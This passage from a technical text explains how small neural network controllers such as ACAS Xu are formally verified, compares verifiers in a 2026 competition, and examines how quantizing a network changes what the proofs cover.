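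The numerical bounds cover fewer cases than the verbal description does. Headings run from −π to π, so an exactly opposite heading is both 3.14 and −3.14, and "ψ ≥ 3.10" covers only intruders that deviate from it to one side. An intruder one degree off to the other side falls outside the box. The distances are also so short that the aircraft, closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, would meet in under a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. Property 3 therefore checks that the network behaves sensibly at close range. Showing that the advice comes early enough would take further properties at greater distances.

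### Properties for a network that estimates a number

The ACAS Xu networks choose among five actions, but many embedded networks estimate a quantity. Collins Aerospace has supplied verifier developers with three networks that estimate remaining useful life, or how long a component such as a bearing can keep running. Each takes 400 to 800 readings from several sensors over a window of time and has 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Collins Aerospace (2023) used this application to demonstrate formal methods as a means of meeting certification objectives. The work was part of a joint project that EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* places within learning assurance.

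Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property for these networks. In the formulas below, f is the network, x is an input from the test data, and x′ is a changed version of x.

- **Robustness.** Between 2 and 16 of the readings may change by up to a set percentage, from 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay close to its original value: if x′ lies within those limits of x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.
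- **Monotonicity.** Readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the estimate must move the right way. For example, if x′ shows more wear than x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- **If-then.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range: if a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every reading i, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

A network that always output "100 hours" would pass every robustness property and, since 100 ≤ 100, every monotonicity property. Only an if-then property could catch it. Robustness and monotonicity are still worth proving because engineers can generate these properties automatically around any test point, without knowing the right answer at every nearby input. But they cover only the area around each chosen point, while an if-then property can cover a whole operating range. In 2026, seven verifiers proved 45 of the 62 instances of these properties and found counterexamples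 to the other 17.

Katz and colleagues also tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness, meaning that the network gives the same advisory throughout a small box around a chosen point. At one of their five points, Reluplex found an input point that changed the advisory when each input value could move by up to 0.05, and proved that none existed at 0.025. The largest safe change at that point is between those two values. This limit varied from point to point, so one robustness figure for the whole network would mean little.

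A stronger version requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the range, give similar outputs. To check this, a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. In 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing properties, added support for properties that involve several runs of one network, such as this one, or several networks, such as a comparison between a network and its compressed version.

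### Requirements that resist this form

Safety properties are harder to state for a runway detector. The requirement might be "report a runway whenever the image contains one", but the inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write inequalities on pixels that pick out exactly the images with a runway in them. Engineers can instead write a robustness property for one labelled photograph, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when any of its pixels change slightly. This covers sensor noise on that photograph, but not fog, a wet surface or a different airport.

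One way round this is to put a second network in front of the first. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in which a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead from the distance to it and four values that vary the scene. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, and 12 of those were violations. A similar benchmark covers an aircraft that taxis by camera, with its sideways position, heading error and two scene values as inputs. Each proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Engineers therefore don't have to define which images show a runway, but they do have to establish that the generator produces everything the camera will see, which they can do only by testing.

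Requirements about frequency are hard to express this way for a different reason. "Fewer than one wrong advisory in 10,000 encounters" depends on how often each situation occurs, which a box of inputs does not specify. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that verifiers of this type cover a single instant, so requirements about outcomes over time, such as "the aircraft never collide", need a model of how the aircraft move.

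### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify on paper. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes:

z1 = 0.7x1 − 0.4x2 + 0.1, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = −0.3x1 + 0.8x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = 0.6h1 + 0.5h2

The property is y ≤ 0.75 for every allowed input.

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The largest z1 is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the smallest is −1.0, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.2. Similarly, z2 lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and h2 between 0 and 1.1. The output is then at most 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.27. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because z1 reaches its maximum at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and z2 at the opposite corner, so no single input can maximize both.

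Splitting the problem by the state of each neuron removes the looseness. A ReLU neuron is *active* when its sum is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once the states of both neurons are fixed, y is a linear formula, so its largest value over the input square is at a corner.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output y | Largest value | At (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
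| Active | Inactive | 0.42x1 − 0.24x2 + 0.06 | 0.72 | (1, −1) |
| Inactive | Active | −0.15x1 + 0.4x2 | 0.55 | (−1, 1) |
| Active | Active | 0.27x1 + 0.16x2 + 0.06 | 0.49 | (1, 1) |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | anywhere |

Every input falls into one of the four cases, so y never exceeds 0.72 and the property holds, with a margin of only 0.03. If the limit had been 0.70, the corner (1, −1) would have been a counterexample.

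### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Two neurons give four cases, but the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could give 2³⁰⁰. Practical verifiers therefore replace most of the case-splitting with a better approximation than intervals. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive, so neither needs approximating. Otherwise the ReLU curve bends inside the interval, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

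αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. This is the *linear relaxation* of ReLU. Unlike an interval, it records how each neuron depends on the inputs, so opposing effects can cancel.

In the example, the upper lines are h1 ≤ (1.2/2.2)(z1 + 1) and h2 ≤ 0.5z2 + 0.55. Substituting these into y, and then writing z1 and z2 in terms of the inputs, gives

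y ≤ 0.154x1 + 0.069x2 + 0.635

The right-hand side is at most 0.86 on the input square, a much tighter bound than 1.27 but still above 0.75. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer back to the inputs, which is called *bound propagation*. The result is sound, but each approximated neuron adds slack, which accumulates from layer to layer.

When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits. Suppose it divides the problem by the state of neuron 1 and keeps the relaxation for neuron 2. If neuron 1 is active, h1 equals z1 and the bound becomes

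y ≤ 0.345x1 − 0.04x2 + 0.335 ≤ 0.72

If neuron 1 is inactive, only neuron 2 contributes and y is at most 0.55. Both bounds are below 0.75, so two cases are enough, compared with four in the hand proof. The verifier could also have split the input range at x1 = 0, and the relaxations would then give bounds of 0.61 for the lower half and 0.72 for the upper half.

*Branch and bound* is the general form of this procedure. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems and computes a bound for each. It discards a subproblem if the bound proves the property, and it runs the network on promising points in the others to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits a remaining subproblem by a neuron's state or an input's range. Once it has fixed every neuron's state, no approximation is left, so the method is complete for ReLU networks given enough time. Splitting input ranges suits networks like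 ACAS Xu, which have five inputs, but becomes impractical when hundreds of inputs vary freely.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, is named after two parameters it uses to tighten bounds. α is the free slope in the lower line, which matters whenever a neuron feeds the output through a negative weight. If the output of the example were 0.6h1 − 0.5h2, setting α = 0 for neuron 2 would give an upper bound of 0.72, which is exact, while α = 1 would give 1.27. The program adjusts thousands of these slopes at once. β is a multiplier on the constraint that a split adds. In a subproblem where z1 ≥ 0, adding β × z1 to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β makes it tighter. Graphics processors run these calculations on many subproblems in parallel.

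### Solvers, and why the worst case is hard

Verifiers can also use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general tool that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, combining yes-or-no choices with arithmetic. Engineers give it the network's equations and the negation of the property, such as y > 0.75. If the solver shows that no values fit, the property holds. Any values it finds are a counterexample. Each neuron becomes an either-or condition, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these conditions as the cause of the exponential growth in the search.

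Mixed-integer solvers, a standard tool in planning and logistics, work with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. One extra variable b, equal to 0 or 1, describes a neuron exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 these force h = z, and with b = 0 they force h = 0. To get quick bounds, the solver temporarily lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the inequalities to the upper line of the linear relaxation. Tight values of l and u therefore matter here too. For neuron 1 in the example, the line allows at most 0.55 when z1 is 0. With −1,000 and 1,000 as safe limits, it would allow 500. α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation to get tight limits before passing some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.

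All these methods can fail to finish, and Katz and colleagues proved that this comes from the problem itself. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions is *NP-complete*. Any proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete, in which true-or-false variables must satisfy many clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron computes that clause:

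1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

Each clause's result is 0 if all three of its parts are false and 1 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the results for all n clauses, and the property is about whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude them. The condition printed in the 2017 paper still accepts 0.5. To fix this, we can add two more neurons per variable to compute |x − 0.5| and require the result to equal 0.5, which leaves only 0 and 1.

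NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it gives no reason to expect a controller trained for a smooth physical task to be one of them.

### Reluplex on ACAS Xu, 2017

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle networks of this size. It is based on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities that starts from trial values and repeatedly corrects those that break a limit. Katz and colleagues extended the method to let a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input.

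The worked example in the Reluplex paper uses a two-neuron network that computes |x|, and looks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output lies between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, which requires one neuron to output 0.5. That neuron's input sum is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and the network's equations then set x to 0.5. This input satisfies every condition, and the algorithm found it without splitting any neuron into separate active and inactive cases. Reluplex split a neuron only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter bounds often settled the rest.

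Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple properties of two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per property. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each and ran out of time on the others. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The mixed-integer encoding for Gurobi used a single "very large" constant in place of l and u, which may have contributed to the timeouts.

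They then checked each of the ten safety properties on the networks it was meant for, in 171 runs. A proof ended 130 runs, a counterexample ended 36, and five timed out. The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 accounted for more than four and a half of those days, with 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and timed out on the remaining four.

Almost all the counterexamples came from property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when a slow intruder is far away. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the requirement. The other counterexample, to property 8, exposed a real defect in one network. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, the network could advise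 something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". This disagreed with the table the network was meant to imitate, as simulations had already shown. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

### The 2026 competition

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a tool that gives up or runs out of time scores zero. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it with a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They scale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally, regardless of how many instances it has.

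The ACAS Xu benchmark applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances. A limit of 116 seconds per instance keeps the total within six hours. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. These 47 failures are not 47 defects, because the benchmark includes the failures of property 2 that the researchers had accepted and adds 15 combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues had left out.

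The table gives each tool's results on ACAS Xu and its total wrong answers on the 3,373 instances in the main part of the contest, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Place | Tool | ACAS Xu proofs (of 139) | ACAS Xu counterexamples (of 47) | Wrong answers, ACAS Xu | Wrong answers, all main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
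| 3 | PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | 955 |

Three tools solved every run, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 proofs in the results list, where Reluplex had often taken hours. Part of the improvement comes from modern hardware, but much of it comes from better bounds and splitting strategies. For a ReLU controller with five inputs and 300 neurons, proving a well-stated property of the real-valued network is now routine.

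Larger networks remain difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 instances on a new benchmark of image classifiers that the organisers selected for difficulty. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and also found persistent problems with scaling and little validation in real systems. The lack of validation is the more serious problem for small controllers, since scaling hardly affects them any more.

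The counts of wrong answers combine two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the verifier reports a violation without a valid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time. The more serious error is reporting a proof of a false property, which could let a dangerous controller through. Agate's 955 errors were mostly false alarms, because they came largely from a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. At least two of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu must also have been false alarms, because it answered correctly for all but one of the false properties.

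NeuralSAT's 94 errors are more troubling because it was a leading tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had listed it in second place the year before. Eight of the errors were on SoundnessBench, a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods struggle to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed that benchmark, also made its only error there. Another benchmark uses the NP-completeness proof to create test cases. Its creator built networks from 100 logic puzzles with known answers, and three tools gave wrong answers on some of them.

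A verifier can make no mistakes on a benchmark and still be unsound. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports a proof if it finds none, so its developer describes its proofs as unsound. It made no mistakes on ACAS Xu, where it reported 115 correct proofs.

Tools can also still disagree after the organisers' checks. For 50 properties of a car's adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property must therefore have received both verdicts, yet neither tool lost points. This is probably because, under the rounding rule, a counterexample that breaks a property only within the numerical tolerance earns points but does not refute another tool's proof. A property with such a thin margin is a poor basis for approval whichever tool is right, and engineers would do better to set a limit that the network meets by a clear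 margin.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs that run on graphics processors and rely on approximate arithmetic. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues stated that this did not guarantee soundness. Two developers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. It made no errors in the contest, but an aviation authority would still want a reason to trust its answers on new problems.

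Anyone can check a counterexample without trusting the verifier, by running the network on it. *Proof production* makes a "proved" answer checkable too. The verifier records why each case is safe, and a small, separate program called the proof checker confirms the record. The checker does no searching, so it can be simple and slow, and it can use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

For the two-neuron network, the record could consist of one split and a few multipliers. Where neuron 1 is active, the checker starts from y = 0.6z1 + 0.5h2 and carries out three steps:

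1. Take 0.5 times the inequality h2 ≤ 0.5z2 + 0.55. This gives y ≤ 0.345x1 − 0.04x2 + 0.335.
2. Add 0.345 times the inequality x1 ≤ 1.
3. Add 0.04 times the inequality −x2 ≤ 1. This gives y ≤ 0.72.

Where neuron 1 is inactive, the multipliers are 0.5 for the same inequality on h2, 0.075 for −x1 ≤ 1 and 0.2 for x2 ≤ 1, which gives y ≤ 0.55. The checker must also confirm that z2 lies between −1.1 and 1.1, since the inequality for h2 depends on it, and that the two cases cover all inputs. It does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers, because if a bug or a rounding error made one of them wrong, the sum would not come out below 0.75 and the checker would reject the proof. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so the method works for every case that a linear solver can rule out.

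Checkable proofs can be large. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits for each network on which it proved property 1, and a record of such a run would need multipliers for every final case. Verifiers with tighter bounds need fewer cases and produce shorter records. Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as future work in 2017. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues describe research on them as growing, but the competition still lists them only as a long-term requirement.

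Proof production would fit aviation practice well, since DO-330 requires qualification only where nobody verifies a tool's output. The applicant could leave the verifier, a research program that changes every year, unqualified and concentrate the qualification effort on a much smaller independent checker. The applicant would still have to trust the inputs, because the checker has to read the same network file and property as the verifier. If an engineer typed the heading limit of property 3 with the wrong sign, the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A checked proof about the real-valued network also does not cover rounding on the target, so the checker would need to work from the arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

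## Compressing the network and what that changes

Engineers can fit a network onto its target hardware by removing weights, training a smaller network to imitate the original, storing the numbers as shorter floating-point values, converting them to small integers, or reducing each weight to a single bit. Projects often combine several of these methods, and each produces a network that differs from the one the proof covers.

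### Ways to shrink a network

*Pruning* removes weights, usually those closest to zero, and then retrains the rest to make up for the loss. If the removed weights are scattered, the program has to store the position of every weight that remains. An ACAS Xu network with half of its 13,000 weights removed would still take 13,000 bytes at one byte per weight and one byte per position, as much as an unpruned 8-bit version. Removing whole neurons avoids the need to store positions. Cutting each hidden layer from 50 neurons to 40 leaves 8,400 weights, 35% fewer, and the same code runs with shorter loops.

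*Distillation* trains a small network on the outputs of a larger one. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) used the original ACAS Xu networks to train five smaller ones with two hidden layers of 25 neurons. Each has 875 weights, about a fifteenth as many as an original network. A distilled network has entirely new weights, so engineers have to prove every property from scratch.

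The other methods keep the network's shape but store its numbers in fewer bits. A 16-bit floating-point number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, but the STM32F405's floating-point unit calculates only in 32 bits, so on that chip the shorter format saves memory but not time. Using 8-bit or 16-bit integers avoids floating-point arithmetic. Binary weights use the fewest bits. Each weight is +1 or −1, usually multiplied by a scale shared by the whole layer, so most multiplications become additions or subtractions. Rounding an ordinary trained network this coarsely normally ruins it, so designers train binary networks with binary weights from the start.

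The table gives the memory that the ACAS Xu weights and biases need in each format. The integer rows are calculated with 32-bit biases, which are usual in integer code.

| Format of the weights | One network | All 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 53.2 KB | 2.4 MB |
| 16-bit floating point | 26.6 KB | 1.2 MB |
| 16-bit integer | 27.2 KB | 1.2 MB |
| 8-bit integer | 14.2 KB | 0.64 MB |
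| 3-bit integer | 6.1 KB | 0.27 MB |
| Binary | 2.8 KB | 0.13 MB |

Only the last three rows fit in the STM32F405's 1 MB of flash memory.

### What shorter numbers save in energy

According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), 8-bit integer arithmetic uses about a twentieth of the energy of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and additions can use as little as a thirtieth. The savings for a whole network are smaller because the processor also uses energy to fetch data and run loops. In *The Cambrian Explosion of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication for Quantized Deep Learning Inference* (2025), quantization cut the energy for one pass of an image classifier from 0.98 to 0.20 joules on an Arm Cortex-A78AE, a processor core designed for vehicles.

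Whether an 8-bit network runs faster than a 32-bit one depends on the processor's instructions. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one image classifier in both versions on several processors. The 8-bit version was 2.11 times faster on the Cortex-A78AE, which has an instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. It was 1.65 times slower on the Cortex-A53, which lacks that instruction.

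On common microcontrollers, computing with 16-bit integers can take as little time and energy as computing with 8-bit ones. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (Liu and Paaßen, 2026) examines the Armv7E-M architecture, which the STM32F405 uses. One of its instructions multiplies two pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds the results in a single cycle, but it has no equivalent for four 8-bit pairs. The program must first unpack 8-bit numbers to 16 bits, so four multiplications take 12 instructions in 8-bit code and 6 in 16-bit code. At one instruction per cycle, one pass through an ACAS Xu network on the STM32F405 would use roughly 30 microjoules with 8-bit numbers and 15 with 16-bit ones, not counting memory delays. In Liu and Paaßen's measurements of whole networks, the 16-bit version took similar or less time and energy, and its quantization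 errors were about ten times smaller, but it needs about twice the memory.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can use numbers of any width. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) ran controllers on a small FPGA, where computing each action took microseconds and used microjoules of energy.

### The quantization formula

Integer quantization turns each number x into an integer q:

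q = clamp(round(x / s) + p, q_min, q_max)

The *scale* s is the size of one step. The *zero point* p is the integer that represents zero, and it lets the integers cover a lopsided range such as −1 to 3. Clamping replaces any result outside the permitted integers with the nearest permitted one. The integer q represents the value s(q − p).

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give an example with s = 0.1, p = 10 and the integers 0 to 255:

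- 3.7 becomes 47, which stands for exactly 3.7.
- 3.75 becomes 48, which stands for 3.8, an error of 0.05.
- 30 would become 310, so clamping reduces it to 255, which stands for 24.5, an error of 5.5.

Rounding can never cause an error of more than half a step, but the error from clamping has no such limit.

In fixed-point arithmetic the zero point is 0 and the step is a power of two, such as ¼ or ⅛. A network with F *fractional bits* has steps of 2⁻ᶠ. Because the step is a power of two, the processor can rescale a number by shifting its bits. Every layer needs rescaling because the sum of the products has the scale of the inputs times the scale of the weights, and the next layer uses its own scale. Liu and Paaßen point out that with shifts alone, a factor of 0.1 would have to become 0.125, an error of 25%. Newer code multiplies by a 32-bit integer before shifting. For a factor of 0.1, it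 can multiply by 1,717,986,918 and shift right by 34 bits, which is accurate to within a billionth.

The scale also has to suit the range of values. For weights, that range is known after training. For activations (the values that pass between layers), engineers usually run a few hundred sample inputs and record the largest values. A range that is too wide makes every step coarse, and one that is too narrow causes clamping. For a small controller, a better method is to have a verifier compute limits on each neuron that hold for all permitted inputs. A scale based on those limits prevents clamping but makes the steps somewhat larger.

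### Three sources of change

Rounding a weight changes the function that the network computes. The change to the weight is the same on every run, and its effect grows with the size of the value the weight multiplies.

**Rounding activations** adds an error that varies with the input. These errors don't build up over time in a feed-forward network, because each run starts afresh, but they can in an estimator that stores its last answer and updates it. For example, if a battery's charge is stored as an 8-bit number, one step is 0.39 percentage points. If each update should lower the charge by 0.1 points, every result rounds back to the stored value and the estimate never falls. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyses this kind of freezing. The program can prevent it by keeping the rounded-off remainder and adding it to the next update.

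Clamping and overflow can cause much larger errors. In some of their tests, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cut the range of the activations to 80% of the maximum, which gives finer steps but clamps the highest values. They then computed the largest gap between the top two scores at which they could not rule out a changed answer. On a network that predicts credit defaults, going from 12 to 16 bits reduced this gap only from 0.29 to 0.23, because more bits make the steps finer but don't help with values that are out of range. With the full range, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.005.

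Overflow happens when a sum grows too large for the register that holds it. In ordinary machine arithmetic the result then wraps around, so a large positive sum can become negative. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of over 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers, far more than the 50 that an ACAS Xu neuron adds, but three products of the largest 16-bit numbers overflow it. Liu and Paaßen therefore add 16-bit products in a 64-bit register, which takes no extra time on these chips.

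### More bits are not always safer

The two-neuron network from the previous section satisfies the property y ≤ 0.75. The table shows the effect of rounding only its weights and biases to the nearest step, with everything else exact. The largest output always occurs at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where neuron 2 is inactive, so only the numbers for neuron 1 affect it.

| Fractional bits | Weights of neuron 1 | Bias | Output weight | Largest y | y ≤ 0.75 |
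|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Holds |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | Holds |
| 3 | 0.75, −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.781 | Fails |
| 4 | 0.6875, −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.742 | Holds |

With both 2 and 3 bits, neuron 1 reaches 1.25 instead of 1.2. The outcomes differ because the output weight of 0.6 rounds down to 0.5 with 2 bits and up to 0.625 with 3. The 2-bit network is the least accurate of the three and passes only because its errors happen to lower the output. If the property had been "y is at least 0.7 at this corner", the 2-bit network would have failed and the other two would have passed. Extra bits make the rounding errors smaller, but the direction of the errors follows no pattern, so a proof at one width does not guarantee the property at another.

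Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that adding bits can make a quantized network less robust. They built a small network by hand that resists small input changes with 1 and 3 fractional bits but not with 2. They also quantized an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits to total word lengths of 6 to 10 bits. For each test image, a solver that models integer arithmetic exactly searched for a change of one or two grey levels per pixel that would alter the classifier's answer.

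Of the 244 images whose robustness could be settled at every bit width, the network classified 69.7% correctly and robustly at 6 bits, 86.5% at 7, 88.9% at 8, and 91.4% at both 9 and 10, the same as the real-valued network. Although this share never fell as bits were added, some individual images were robust at 7 bits but could be attacked at 9 and 10. Proofs about the real-valued network also did not reliably hold for the quantized network at low widths. At 6 bits, 25% of the images were robust in the real-valued network but not in the quantized one. This fell to 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4% at 10.

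Later work supports the average trend. In *QEBVerif* (2022), an 8-bit network stayed robust as the permitted input change grew, while the 4-bit version became steadily less robust. Comparing two widths cannot show how often the result for a single input reverses, and the reversals reported in 2020 still seem to lack a direct replication. They do follow from arithmetic, though, as the two-neuron example shows. A safety property can fail at a single input, so engineers should check the exact width they will deploy.

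### Quantizing after training or during it

*Post-training quantization* rounds a finished network. It needs no retraining, and engineers can measure or bound the error against the verified real-valued network. *Quantization-aware training* simulates the rounding during training, so that the training can find weights that still work after rounding.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested both methods on small networks for two tables of personal data. In all seven configurations that they quantized to 8 bits both ways, networks trained for quantization disagreed with the floating-point network between a half and three quarters less often. In one configuration, the disagreement rate fell from 3.03% to 1.03%.

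The gain can be much larger at very low bit widths. Kresse and Lampert trained controllers for five simulated robot tasks with 2 or 3 bits per weight and per activation. These performed about as well as 32-bit controllers, as long as the inputs kept enough precision, and performed better when the inputs were noisy. This is the most encouraging evidence for small controllers, but the study measured average reward in simulation, which can hide rare failures.

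Training for quantization changes the network's real-valued weights, so a proof about the earlier network no longer applies, even before rounding. Anyone who plans to use it should do so before proving anything.

Post-training quantization depends on the sample inputs used to set the activation ranges. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) quantized the image classifier ResNet-50 twice with the same software but different sets of 256 sample images. The two 8-bit versions gave different answers on 3.44% of test images, so the sample set belongs in the network's records along with the weights. Post-training quantization can also fail outright. On two compact image networks, the standard 8-bit procedures of four conversion tools reduced accuracy by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

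### Changed answers behind a steady average

Smaller changes are harder to notice from accuracy alone. In one of Rane's tests, 8-bit quantization lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on 7,854 images by only 0.15 points but changed its answer on 4.07% of them, or about 320. Accuracy barely changed because quantization corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones. In the other 100 or so cases, one wrong answer replaced another. All 34 conversions that kept ordinary 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every answer, so the changes came from the 8-bit step.

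Other tests show the same pattern. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) rounded the weights of an image classifier to 6 bits. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points, but 5.3% of the answers changed. Shin found that an 8-bit network can give different answers on different processors, even with identical weights and scales. Pairs of processors that used different integer routines agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, while the 32-bit version gave the same 1,000 answers on all the processors tested.

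The changed answers are concentrated near *decision boundaries*, where the top two scores are almost equal. In one of Rane's 8-bit networks, 84% of the changed answers were on the 10% of images with the smallest gap between those scores. Kiselev found that 24.5% of answers near a boundary changed, compared with 5.3% overall. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), a small network changed its answer on 27 of 1,000 images. Its average confidence on those images had been 0.42, compared with 0.83 on the full set.

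Kiselev gives the reason in one inequality. If quantization moves every score by at most η, the best score can fall by η while a rival rises by η, so the answer can change only where the gap is 2η or less. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats the error in the gap as random, with a typical size σ, and estimates the probability that an answer changes as

P(change) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where m is the original gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 16% when the gap equals σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ. Across 30 quantized versions of language models that score text, at least 89% of the changes occurred at gaps below 2σ. For a given input, however, the error is always the same. The formula can predict how many answers will change across a large test set, but it cannot show that a particular answer is safe.

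For an advisory system, a boundary is where the advice switches, for example from "clear of conflict" to a turn. Near a boundary, the two advisories have nearly equal scores, so they should be nearly equally good if the scores are accurate, and one changed advisory may matter little. But the change also alters the flight path, and therefore every later input to the network.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters of 300 seconds with their small ACAS Xu networks and compared the aircraft's path with its path under the floating-point networks. The average difference was 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12, 72,104 at 8 and 1,295,527 at 4. The last figure cannot be a distance between two positions, because even at 1,200 feet per second, the top of the ACAS Xu speed range, two paths from the same starting point could be at most 720,000 feet apart after 300 seconds. The figures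 are probably sums over the 300 one-second steps, which would make the average separation about 240 feet at 8 bits and 4,300 at 4. The ranking of the bit widths is still believable, but the paper describes the 8-bit paths as more than 13 miles apart, which is probably wrong. In one encounter, the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other.

A controller that outputs a steering angle or motor speed has no gap between scores to absorb small errors, so every error reaches the actuator. Networks that estimate a quantity have the same problem, and Liu and Paaßen found that 8-bit rounding hurt them more than networks that choose a category. *Real-Time Smart Self-Mixing Interferometry Sensor With Embedded Neural Network* (2026) uses 16 bits for a laser sensor because the extra speed of 8 bits did not justify the loss in prediction quality.

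Someone who controls the training can also build a network that behaves well in full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

### Methods that preserve the original behaviour

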